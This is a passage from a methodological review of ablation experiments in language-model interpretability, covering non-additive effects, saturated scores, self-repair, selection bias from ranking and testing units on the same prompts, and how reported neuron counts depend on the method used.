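In the last example, the score is a loss equal to the squared distance from a target, and the effect of an ablation is the rise in loss. The network's output is 1 above the target, so the loss is 1, and each of the three units contributes 1 to the output. Ablating any one of them puts the output on target and lowers the loss by 1. Ablating all three leaves the output 2 below the target and raises the loss to 4, so the units together reduce the loss even though each seems harmful when ablated alone.

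Researchers sometimes report the sum of units' separate effects as if it were the effect of ablating those units together. In *Stream Recursion Model (SRM)*, Sorensen, Brock and colleagues (2026) built a language model that divides its computation among 32 parallel streams. They ablated each stream alone and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The top nine streams made up about half of the summed effect, and the top 19 about 80%. If every stream had an equal effect, reaching those shares would take 16 and 26 streams, so the concentration is moderate.

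Sorensen and colleagues describe the nine streams as accounting for half of the "total causal impact", but they measured 32 impacts separately. Ablating the nine together could have a quite different effect, even if the streams don't interact. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Ablating two streams that shift the logits equally in the same direction therefore has four times the effect of ablating one. If the shifts are in opposite directions, they cancel and there is no effect.

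### Importance scores for reasoning

A score can also make an effect look concentrated. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by 10 logits. Four heads contribute 7, 1, 1 and 1 to this lead. The researcher measures the loss on the right answer, which is ln(1 + e^(−lead)).

| Heads ablated | Lead | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.00005 |
| One small head | 9 | 0.00012 |
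| All three small heads | 7 | 0.0009 |
| The large head | 3 | 0.049 |
| All four | 0 | 0.693 |

The large head provides 70% of the lead, but when the four heads are ablated one at a time, it accounts for 99.5% of the summed rise in loss. The score is *saturated*, meaning that the intact model is so confident that losing a small head barely changes the loss. Yet ablating the large head alone causes only 7% of the rise that comes from ablating all four together.

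Himanshu Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found this problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. To find which attention heads could be pruned without damaging the reasoning, Mishra replaced each head's output with its mean and recorded the rise in loss on one of three sets of tokens: the final answer with the reasoning in view, the reasoning itself, or the final answer with the reasoning removed.

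The reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives its final answer, so the model only has to copy it. The average loss on the final answer was at most 0.0036, which corresponds to a typical probability of at least 99.6% for each correct token. Without the reasoning, the loss rose by 1.2 to 1.7.

Mishra tested two distilled models, which had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs, and two ordinary instruction-tuned models of matching size. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy the model lost on school math problems when Mishra pruned by answer tokens instead of reasoning tokens.

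| Model | Share of the top head | Gini coefficient | Accuracy cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 0.969 | 0.987 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Instruct, 1.5B | 0.260 | 0.916 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| Distilled, 7B | 0.996 | 0.997 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Instruct, 7B | 0.598 | 0.843 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

In each of the two distilled models, one head holds at least 97% of the importance. The instruct models' concentration also ranks differently on the two measures, since the smaller model has the higher Gini coefficient but the larger model's top head holds a greater share of the importance.

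Mishra ranked heads by reasoning tokens and pruned from the bottom until the model's accuracy had roughly halved. This took 40 of 336 heads in the small distilled model and 44 in the small instruct model. Pruning the same number by the answer-token ranking removed most of the remaining accuracy. That ranking keeps one head from being pruned and orders the others almost arbitrarily. The results for the 7B models come from three repetitions instead of five and vary too much to show whether the ranking matters there.

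Scoring the answer with the reasoning removed avoids saturation, but pruning by that score was just as bad. The small distilled model lost 27.6 points and the small instruct model lost 35.9, so saturation can't fully explain the loss. The advantage seems to come from scoring the reasoning itself.

Before running the test, Mishra also predicted that more concentrated models would lose more accuracy. The correlation was in the opposite direction (−0.80), but it is based on four models, two of which had unresolved results, and Mishra leaves the question open.

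The dominant head in the distilled models is probably still important. It ranked first in all five calibration samples and under the reasoning-token score. In a preliminary test, ablating it alone reduced accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the small distilled model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the large one. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, because the test compared it with only three random heads, and ablating one of those lowered the large model's accuracy by 45 points. Even if the head is important, the 97% is misleading because it implies that the other heads hardly matter.

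### When single neurons are too weak to measure

Mishra then studied the 250,880 MLP neurons of the small distilled model, measuring effects on the loss on reasoning tokens. The median effect of ablating one neuron was 0.000024. Disturbances no larger than rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

The rankings were correspondingly unreliable. Mishra calculated the scores separately on two halves of the data and compared the two rankings. Their agreement, called *split-half reliability*, is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. It was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. The next section explains how low reliability affects ablation results measured on the data used for ranking.

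Mishra also compared summed and joint effects in 50 groups of 100 neurons. The summed effect was negative in every group, which would mean the neurons were harming the model. But the joint effect was positive in 45 of the groups. It was also typically about a tenth the size of the summed effect.

Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons, but cancellation alone can't make the sum differ from the joint effect. If effects add, the two are equal however much cancels, as in the opposed pair above. The neurons may interact, as in the network that overshoots, or the difference may come from measurement error. The typical joint effect rises above the floor of 0.0001 at a group size of about 100, so the typical summed effect must be around 0.001, or 0.00001 per neuron. A consistent error of a tenth of the floor per neuron would be enough to produce that sum.

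The result also does not show that all neurons matter equally. Ablating the top 1% of neurons together raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by no more than 0.085. A ranking can be too noisy to order individual neurons and still identify a set of 2,500 that matters far more than a random set.

### When strong neurons nearly add up

Liu and colleagues found almost perfect additivity in the refusal neurons of Qwen3 4B. They took the 15 top-ranked neurons, ablated all 105 pairs, and divided the size of each interaction by the pair's joint effect:

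violation = |E({i, j}) − E({i}) − E({j})| / |E({i, j})|

When at least one neuron in a pair had a clearly measurable effect of its own, the pair's joint effect differed from the sum of the two individual effects by about 2% on average (a violation of 0.022).

This is compatible with Mishra's result because the two studies tested different kinds of neuron. Liu and colleagues tested a few strong neurons in a single circuit, each of which changed the refusal gap by 0.56 logits on average. Mishra tested neurons whose separate effects on a long piece of reasoning were mostly smaller than rounding error. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test on two models where single neurons had weak effects, noise also obscured the result.

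| Model | Average single effect | Violation, same layer | Violation, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

The last two rows do not show strong interactions. If two neurons contribute 0.02 each and an error makes their joint effect look like 0.02 instead of 0.04, the violation is already 1.

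Neurons in the same layer should interact less than neurons in different layers, since they read the same input and ablating one leaves the others' activations unchanged. Liu and colleagues say that effects within a layer add exactly. That holds for the layer's output, but the effect of ablating two neurons on later layers can differ from the sum of their separate effects, which may be why the violation of additivity in Llama is 0.064 rather than 0.

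The effects of neurons can nearly add in pairs but not in larger sets, because a set of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and their small interactions can accumulate. Liu and colleagues therefore also predicted the joint effect of whole sets from each neuron's activation and its coupling to the output. In Qwen3 4B, the prediction for the top 50 neurons was within 4% of the measured value. In Llama 3.2 3B, the measured effect was 11% larger than predicted for 50 neurons and 37% larger for 1,000.

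Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying in the neurons' activations from a question about the first step alone (which country?) often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the sum of the neurons' individual effects predicted a subset's joint effect well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), but the joint effect was only about 80% of the sum.

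Only about 1% of the pairs had an interaction that reached Yavuz's threshold of 5% of the full group's effect. But interactions below that threshold can add up to the whole shortfall. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, so if the group's effect is a fifth less than the sum of the neurons' individual effects, an average interaction of only 0.4% of the group's effect per pair would explain the difference.

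Additive effects can also produce redundancy without backup neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it on their own. This can happen when the group's combined effect is larger than needed. If six neurons each reduce the right answer's lead by 1, and the lead is 2.5, any three of them are enough to change the answer.

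### Self-repair

Some units change their contribution when others are ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer increased its effect and partly compensated. They warned that ranking parts by the effect of ablating them therefore gives a distorted picture of the intact network. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this kind of compensation, called *self-repair*, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* when they ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied a lot.

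The best-documented case is the task of choosing the right one of two names in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads write the correct name to the output, and eight others act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads, and the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The measured drop of 0.28 was therefore about a third of the drop without the backups' response. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

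No score calculated one unit at a time in the intact model can reliably find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a unit that never matters. The two differ only after the researcher has removed the main set S, which calls for a *conditional effect*:

E(u given S) = E(S ∪ {u}) − E(S)

One method ranks heads by how much the size of their effect grows after the main heads are ablated. It ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But not every backup head's effect grows this way. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that one backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after they ablated the main heads, while the effects of four others hardly changed.

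Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units often oppose an important unit in the intact model, and that ablating the important unit removes this opposition, which can look like a response to damage. Suppose a core unit adds 10 points to the score and a later unit subtracts 0.3 points for every point the core unit adds. The intact score is 7. Ablating the core unit removes both its 10 points and the later unit's 3-point subtraction, so the score falls by 7. An observer who expected a loss of 10 would see 3 points of "repair", although no unit has taken over the core unit's job.

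To test this, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the core neurons while four models judged statements true or false. Of 81 later units, 68 responded roughly linearly, and 52 of those opposed the core. A backup that switches on after a failure should instead stay flat and then jump. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the test covered only one task and the researchers had selected units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity.

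Ahmad and colleagues also report that one or two core neurons carry 53% to 57% of the verdict. They calculated this share by replacing the neurons' activations with those from the opposite kind of statement, which reverses the signal. Neurons that carried the whole verdict would therefore score 200%, because the swap would turn a lead into an equally large deficit. If the response is linear, just removing the signal would reduce the lead by about 27%.

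Both kinds of compensation can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL reduced the answer's lead by 0.97 logits less than the heads' direct contributions would suggest. Increased contributions from other heads and MLP blocks made up 0.51 of the 0.97 logits. The rest came from heads that normally suppress the answer and from the final rescaling of the residual stream.

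## What goes wrong when units are ranked and tested on the same data?

Testing the top-k set on the same prompts used to rank the units usually overstates its effect. A unit can rank highly partly because it matters and partly because its score happened to be inflated on those prompts, and that inflation disappears on new prompts. This overstatement is called *selection bias*. Comparing the set with random units can't reveal it, because the random units weren't chosen for their scores.

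### Where the luck comes from

Apart from rounding differences, a trained network gives the same result every time it runs the same prompt with the same ablation. Measured effects vary by chance because they depend on which prompts the researcher happened to use. A unit's true effect is its average effect over all the prompts that count as examples of the behaviour, and an experiment estimates this average from a sample.

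Suppose ablating a certain neuron lowers the logit difference by 0.1 on half of all agreement sentences and raises it by 0.1 on the other half. Its average effect over all sentences is therefore 0. But a sample of 100 sentences rarely contains exactly 50 of each kind, so the average effect varies between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A sample with 60 sentences of the first kind gives an average drop of 0.02. Repeating the ablation on the same 100 sentences gives 0.02 again, so it doesn't test whether the effect holds on other sentences.

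This kind of luck can have a large effect. Mishra repeated the pruning experiment, ranking the heads on a fresh sample of 128 worked solutions each time. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the sample was the only source of randomness. Across repetitions, the accuracy gained by ranking on reasoning tokens instead of answer tokens had a standard deviation of 5.9 and 10.4 points in the two smaller models, and 17.5 and 20.5 points in the two larger ones.

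### Ten thousand units with no effect

Suppose a network has 10,000 units, none of which has any true effect. Each unit's score is independent random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher ranks the units by score and takes the top 50.

Those 50 scores average 2.89 and sum to about 145. If the units' effects are additive, ablating all 50 together on the same prompts also has an effect of about 145.

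| | Prompts used for ranking | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50, expected effect | 145 | 0 |
| Random 50, expected effect | 0 | 0 |
| Random 50, standard deviation | 7.1 | 7.1 |

The top set is about 20 standard deviations above the random sets, even though no unit has any effect. If the units are like the neuron above, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 logits, the top 50 appear to account for 1.45 logits, or 42% of the intact score of 3.48 in the pythia-1b example.

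Drawing more random sets doesn't help. If the researcher drew 999 of them, none would come close to the top set, and the formula given earlier would yield a p-value of 0.001. But that formula assumes that the top set was as likely as any other to come first, and the researcher chose it for its scores on the same prompts used in the test.

Repeating the ranking with shuffled labels does reveal the bias. For each sentence, the researcher randomly picks which verb counts as correct, then ranks the units by these labels, ablates the new top 50, and scores the result with the same shuffled labels. In the network above, this also gives an effect of about 145, so ranking alone can produce a number that large.

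The number of prompts affects the bias more than the number of units. Using four times as many prompts halves the random error in the scores, which halves the bias. Choosing the top 50 from 458,752 neurons instead of 10,000 raises their average score only from 2.89 to 3.94 standard deviations.

### How much of the effect remains on new prompts?

Real networks have units with true effects, so part of a top set's score usually remains. Each observed score is the sum of a true effect and luck. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from true effects:

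reliability = variance of true effects / variance of observed scores

If the true effects and the luck both follow bell curves, and the average effect is close to 0, then:

expected effect on new data = reliability × observed effect

For example, if the true effects vary as much as the noise does, the reliability is 0.5 and half of the top set's measured effect disappears on new data. Split-half reliability estimates the share that remains, because the true effects are the same in both halves of the data and the noise differs.

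Mishra's split-half values were 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. By this rule, an effect of 1 on the half used for ranking would shrink to about 0.06 for single neurons and 0.78 for groups. Scores from all the data are more reliable than scores from half of it. The usual correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to measurements of how irrelevant text changes a model's answers. With r for the split-half correlation:

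reliability with all the data = 2r / (1 + r)

The corrected values are 0.11 and 0.88, but these are only illustrative because Mishra reports rank correlations and the rule requires ordinary ones. The estimates are also uncertain. Mishra obtained −0.366 for groups of three neurons, although a true reliability can't be negative.

The bell-curve assumption matters even more. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 units have equal true effects and the rest have none, while the luck still has a standard deviation of 1.

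| True effect of each strong unit | Top 50 on the ranking prompts | Top 50 on new prompts | Share that remains | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 173 | 84 | 49% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 252 | 235 | 93% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 500 | 500 | 100% | 0.33 |

When each strong unit has an effect of 5, the reliability is only 0.11, but 93% of the top set's effect remains. The reliability is low because it is calculated across all 10,000 units, most of which differ only by chance, while the top 50 are nearly all strong units. A low split-half correlation is therefore a reason to test the top set on new prompts, but it doesn't show that the set's effect is due to chance.

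A noisy ranking can also make a behaviour look less concentrated than it is. When each strong unit has an effect of 3, the best 50 units have a total effect of 150. The top-ranked 50 include only about 28 of these, so their total effect on new prompts is 84. Testing them on the prompts used for ranking gives 173, which overestimates the effect of the best 50. The result on new prompts underestimates it, but is correct for the 50 units the researcher selected.

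### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because a brain scanner records about 100,000 small volumes of tissue, called voxels, at once. Researchers often picked the voxels that responded to some condition and then analysed them in the same recordings. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, called this "double dipping". They checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. At least 57 (42%) contained such an analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to judge.

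One study showed how large the distortion can be, using brain recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the recordings before splitting them into two halves, one to train a classifier and the other to test it. The classifier identified both the type of object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy. It did about equally well when the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers.

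When they selected voxels without using the test recordings, accuracy on the random numbers fell to the 50% expected by chance. In the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding had been entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant, so that finding was real but exaggerated. The original analysis had separated the training and test data only after selecting the voxels. To avoid the same error in an ablation experiment, researchers have to split the prompts before they rank the units.

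Selection can also distort a comparison between two conditions when the selected region really is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D, and selected voxels that responded more to A than to D. Testing on the same data then showed a significant difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test would do so in about 5. Researchers could misjudge specificity in an ablation study in the same way. If they rank units on one task's prompts and reuse those prompts when comparing it with a second task, units that matter equally for both will seem specific to the first.

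*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes a related error, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment. Even if the treatment does nothing, the low-activity neurons then seem to become more active and the high-activity neurons less active, because the chance fluctuations that put them in those groups do not recur.

Sajjad and colleagues similarly warn that a classifier used to rank a network's neurons by its weights may memorise its training examples instead of finding information that the neurons carry. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a linear classifier with 100 inputs can always separate 100 examples into two groups, even if the labels are random. A residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a classifier can easily separate a few hundred sentences, and the resulting ranking may reflect those particular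 sentences. As checks, Sajjad and colleagues mention training the classifier on a network with random weights and training it on a control task to see how much it can memorise.

### Four ways of reusing data

Researchers can use the same prompts, template, test results or score twice, and splitting the prompts solves only the first problem.

The basic remedy is to rank the units on some of the prompts and measure the effect of ablating them on the rest. This leaves fewer prompts for each step, so both the ranking and the measured effect become less precise. *Cross-fitting* recovers some of the lost precision. The researcher ranks on half A and tests on half B, then ranks from scratch on half B and tests on half A, and averages the two effects. The two halves may select different units, so the average measures how well the ranking method works when it selects k units. If the researcher merges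 the two sets of units, the merged set needs a test on new prompts.

**Templates.** Many test sentences come from a template with slots for different words. New sentences from the same template share its wording, so any luck that comes from the wording affects both the ranking and the test. Suppose a unit's effect varies between templates with standard deviation τ, and between sentences of one template with standard deviation σ. With T templates and n sentences from each, the standard deviation of the unit's luck is:

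√(τ²/T + σ²/(Tn))

If τ and σ are both 0.1, 300 sentences from one template give a standard deviation of 0.100, while 300 sentences from ten templates give 0.032. Adding more sentences from a single template barely reduces the standard deviation. The remedy is to test on templates that were not used for the ranking. This can change the result substantially. When Munigety rephrased the prompts of the name task, the average effect of ablating a feature roughly halved.

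Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, found that wording had an even stronger effect on a method meant to locate the attention heads responsible for social bias. The prompts make a model choose between two groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Alam asked the same 60 questions in four ways, requesting a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a detailed explanation or one short sentence. The type of prompt alone explained 64% of the variance in the selected heads' score, compared with only 27% for whether the answer was unfair.

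Trying several values of k on the test prompts and reporting the best result also introduces bias, though less than ranking thousands of units on those prompts, because there are fewer candidates. If ten sets of units were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best result would exceed the average by about 1.5 standard deviations. The actual excess is lower because each larger top-k set contains the smaller ones, so their errors are correlated. The choice of k matters most when the claim is about k itself, such as the smallest k that destroys a behaviour. Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing k beforehand, choosing it on a third set of prompts, or reporting the results for every k. The same applies to choosing a ranking method or a replacement value by its test results.

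The method that Alam examined ranks heads by their contribution to answers that a judge labels unfair, then counts the ablation as a success if the same judge labels fewer answers unfair. Testing on new prompts can't correct a fault in the judge, because the method uses the judge's labels both to rank the heads and to measure the effect of ablating them. Alam calls this "construct circularity".

In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the selected heads lowered the share of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points. But 31% of the responses could no longer be classified, so the apparent improvement came from damage to the model. In all the other tests of selected heads, more answers became unfair than became fair. Judging the ablation by a second, independent measure and checking that the output still makes sense would address this problem.

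Shuffling the labels would not have revealed this fault. Alam's head scores had a split-half reliability of about 0.95, which fell to roughly zero with shuffled labels, so they were not due to chance. But among the short answers, the unfair label had a correlation of 0.95 with whether the answer named one of the groups, so the scores could reflect either unfairness or the naming of a group.

Researchers can rank and test units with the same score if their claim concerns only that score. If they use the logit difference for both, they can conclude that the units affect the logit difference, but a claim about refusal or bias needs more evidence. For example, ablating Liu and colleagues' refusal neurons changed how the model worded its refusals but rarely made it comply.

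### How real experiments divide their data

Four of the experiments described earlier differ in how much they reuse.

| Experiment | Data for ranking | Data for testing | Size of the set | Measures for ranking and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words | Three language benchmarks | Four fixed percentages | Activation difference; benchmark score |
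| Li and Subramani | 1,000 examples per task | 200 other examples | Five percentages | Estimated effect; accuracy |
| Arora and colleagues | 300 sentence pairs per template | 40 other pairs from the same template | Full range of sizes | Logit difference for both |
| Ji and colleagues | Prompts from four benchmarks | The same four benchmarks | Chosen by a sweep on those benchmarks | Activation; accuracy |

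AlKhamissi and colleagues have the cleanest design, since they rank and test units on different data and with different measures. Selection still inflates the t-values of their top units. If none of the 131,072 units in Llama 3.1 8B distinguished sentences from made-up words, the top 0.125% would average a t-value of about 3.3 by chance. They used additional sentences and made-up words to examine how selective the units were. The inflated t-values do not bias the ablation results, which come from separate benchmarks.

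Li and Subramani also keep their test examples separate. They use 200, so the standard error of an accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points, and the large falls they report are not due to chance in sampling. They tried several rules for how often a unit must recur across examples, and focused on the 50% rule because stricter rules left the neuron circuits nearly empty. They could see this from the ranking examples alone, so choosing the rule for that reason does not bias the test accuracy.

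The data split used by Arora and colleagues removes luck due to particular sentences, but not luck due to the template. They built a separate circuit for each of four templates, including sentences with relative clauses. Their averages therefore show that the ranking method works on several constructions, but not that any one circuit works on a construction it wasn't built for. Forty pairs also give a fairly imprecise estimate. However, they plot results for the whole range of circuit sizes, so a reader can see whether the result at a particular size is an isolated piece of luck.

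Selection bias concerns generalisation, so it doesn't apply to a claim about one prompt. When Li and Subramani ablated each example's own top-ranked features, they measured exactly how those features affected that example. The result is biased only as an estimate of the same features' effect on other examples. The same is true of the Gemma 2 2B experiment with the 221-fold ratio, which ranked and tested neurons on a single pair of prompts.

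### When is the bias small enough to ignore?

Selection bias arguably matters little when the effect is large and new prompts produce nearly the same ranking. For example, Ji and colleagues took both the prompts for detecting keystone neurons and the test questions from the same four benchmarks, but ablating those neurons reduced every benchmark score to zero. Luck in choosing the prompts could not plausibly explain that. The ablation also ruined the model's predictions on Wikipedia text, which was not used for detection. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, perplexity on that text rose from 13.6 to 879.

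Ji and colleagues also repeated the detection with five groups of prompts that had no prompts in common. The average overlap between two sets, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, ranged from 73.77% to 97.41% across models. Even at the lowest value, two sets of equal size would have 85% of their neurons in common. Two random sets of 90 neurons from this Llama model would almost never have any in common.

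The reply therefore holds for the claim that ablating these neurons destroys the model's abilities. It is weaker for the number 90, because Ji and colleagues increased the size of the set until scores on those benchmarks collapsed. The five prompt groups also covered the same four abilities, so the overlap shows little about which neurons would be selected with other kinds of prompts.

Other rankings are much less stable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies scores for how interpretable a learned feature is. For three of these scores, the ten or twenty highest-scoring features from two random samples of text overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The average score over all features was stable in most conditions, so a stable average doesn't imply that the top-ranked features are stable.

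The overlap between two rankings can also mislead in either direction. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranks connections between components on two halves of the data and compares the top 100. On two language tasks, the halves agreed less in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than in the 12-billion-parameter one. The paper suggests that the larger model has several equivalent routes to the answer, so each half of the data selects different ones. If so, both sets of connections could work equally well on new prompts despite the low overlap.

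In the 12-billion-parameter model, by contrast, the circuits for open-ended judgements were stable but had near-zero faithfulness, so they reproduced almost none of the behaviour. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports a similar problem with ranking units by mean activation. The ranking hardly changed with the amount of data, but switching off the lowest-ranked units badly damaged the models' predictions. A stable ranking rules out luck, but it can still be based on the wrong criterion. Measuring the selected units' effect on new prompts tests for both problems.

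### Choosing between circuits by a validation score

Separate test prompts also don't guarantee that a researcher will select the better of two sets of units. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size for four tasks in pretrained language models. They used one group of prompts to find the circuits, 100 others to choose between them, and another 100 for the final test.

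The choice depended on a faithfulness score, which measured how closely the output probabilities matched the intact model's when only the circuit kept its real signals and the rest were replaced with activations from other prompts. On three of the tasks, the final test counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. On the fourth, which asks the model to complete a range of years, it counted how often the circuit gave a later year than the starting one. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs produced by four circuit-finding methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the final test. With an uninformative score, this would happen about half the time, so the score was useful but not fully reliable.

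Some of these reversals could be luck, since 100 prompts can't reliably separate two nearly equal circuits. The two measures also differ, so a circuit can match the probabilities more closely overall and still give the wrong answer more often. But neither explanation accounts for how much the error rate depended on the replacement value. Geng and colleagues made random changes to published circuits while keeping their size constant, then used the score to choose between the altered versions. On the task with years, they chose wrongly in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs where zeros led to the wrong choice, the chosen circuit gave a later year an average of 25.5 percentage points less often than the rejected one.

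Because the prompts, circuits and final test were the same in both cases, Geng and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the replaced signals, which give the remaining units inputs they wouldn't receive in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the wrong choice had persisted, the better circuit got the better score in 96.

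## What does a count of units mean without the method that chose them?

The statement "50 neurons control this behaviour" describes an experiment as well as a network, so another experiment on the same network can give a different number. To interpret the 50, a reader has to know:

- the ranking method
- the kind of unit, and the pool of units that the researcher could ablate
- the value that replaced each activation, and whether the researcher removed the set or kept only the set
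- the score
- the threshold, meaning how far the score had to move to count as "control"
- the inputs used for ranking and for testing

The choice of threshold alone can change the count several times over. In the refusal experiment by Liu and colleagues, reducing the refusal gap by a third takes 20 neurons, reducing it by half takes 50, and reducing it by 70% takes 200. If "control" means making the model comply with harmful requests, 50 neurons were not enough.

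### Why the count is an upper bound

Suppose a set "controls" a behaviour if ablating it has an effect of at least θ. Write k(r) for the smallest k at which the top-k set under ranking method r reaches θ, and k* for the size of the smallest set of any kind that reaches it. Then:

k* ≤ k(r)

For every ranking method, the number of top-ranked units that must be ablated to produce a given effect is at least the size of the smallest set that would produce it, because the top-k set is one of the sets that could be the smallest. The two numbers are equal only if no smaller set would produce the effect.

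With a threshold of 6, ranking the earlier units P, Q and R by exact single-unit ablation gives a count of 3 because R comes first, but k* is 2 because P and Q together are enough to meet the threshold.

A better ranking method can lower the count without any change in the network. The experiment gives no lower bound on the count, because a smaller untested set might reach the threshold. Even Yavuz's test of every subset of a group of 12 neurons doesn't rule out smaller sets among the neurons outside that group.

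The bound also holds only if the other choices stay the same. A count obtained with mean ablation does not establish how many units zero ablation would require. Researchers measure effects on a sample of prompts, so a set can pass the threshold by chance, and in practice the bound is an estimate.

### One behaviour in one model, counted in several ways

Arora and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the count can change. They studied subject-verb agreement in the base Llama 3.1 8B model, using four sentence templates.

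| Template | Example | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents *are* | The parent *is* |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers *like* | The athlete that the manager *likes* |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like *does* | The athletes that the managers like *do* |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars *have* | The secretary near the cars *has* |

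For each template, they used mean ablation to measure the faithfulness and completeness of top-k sets of many sizes and find how large a circuit had to be.

The first comparison used integrated gradients to rank units. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, the 4,096 numbers that each layer's down-projection adds to the residual stream.

This is probably because the down-projection mixes the neurons together. It can't be because there are more outputs to choose from, since the model has fewer outputs than neurons (131,072 against 458,752). Suppose a single neuron carried the whole agreement signal and contributed equally to the score through all 4,096 outputs of its layer. Ablating that neuron would remove the signal, but removing even half of it at the outputs would mean ablating 2,048 units, although the computation is the same in both cases.

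Arora and colleagues also found that importance scores varied more widely and had more extreme values for neurons than for outputs, so fewer neurons were needed to reach the same total. The highest-scoring outputs were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

Changing the ranking method then lowered the count further. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the difference from learned features disappeared.

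A sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly, which complicates the comparison between learned features and neurons. The leftover error could be included in a circuit as one more unit if its score was high enough. That unit can carry any information the features miss, so 50 features and an error term are not equivalent to 51 neurons.

Neurons have an advantage over MLP outputs in more than one model and with more than one procedure. Arora and colleagues found a similar hundredfold difference in Gemma 2 2B, and much smaller neuron circuits in Gemma 2 9B. Neurons also kept their advantage in Llama when the ranking used single sentences instead of pairs, and when zeros replaced the means.

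The number 200 is less general because the circuits contain only MLP neurons. Every attention head keeps running during the test, so the 200 neurons account only for what the MLPs contribute to agreement.

The 200 units may also include fewer than 200 different neurons, because a neuron counts once for each token at which it belongs to the circuit. On sentences like the one about the secretaries, neuron 12056 in layer 19 ranks highly at the subject, at the preposition and at the noun before the verb, so it counts as three units. Li and Subramani instead add up a neuron's scores over all tokens and ablate it everywhere, so their counts can't be compared directly with these.

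In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues reported three different counts for one kind of question. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, which gave a circuit of 257 neurons. They also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. From the 257, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one related to Texas. Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

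They then tested a single neuron on 50 questions of this kind. Multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. A report of this work could therefore accurately give the count as 257 neurons that passed a score threshold, 23 that seemed interpretable, or one that was enough to change most answers.

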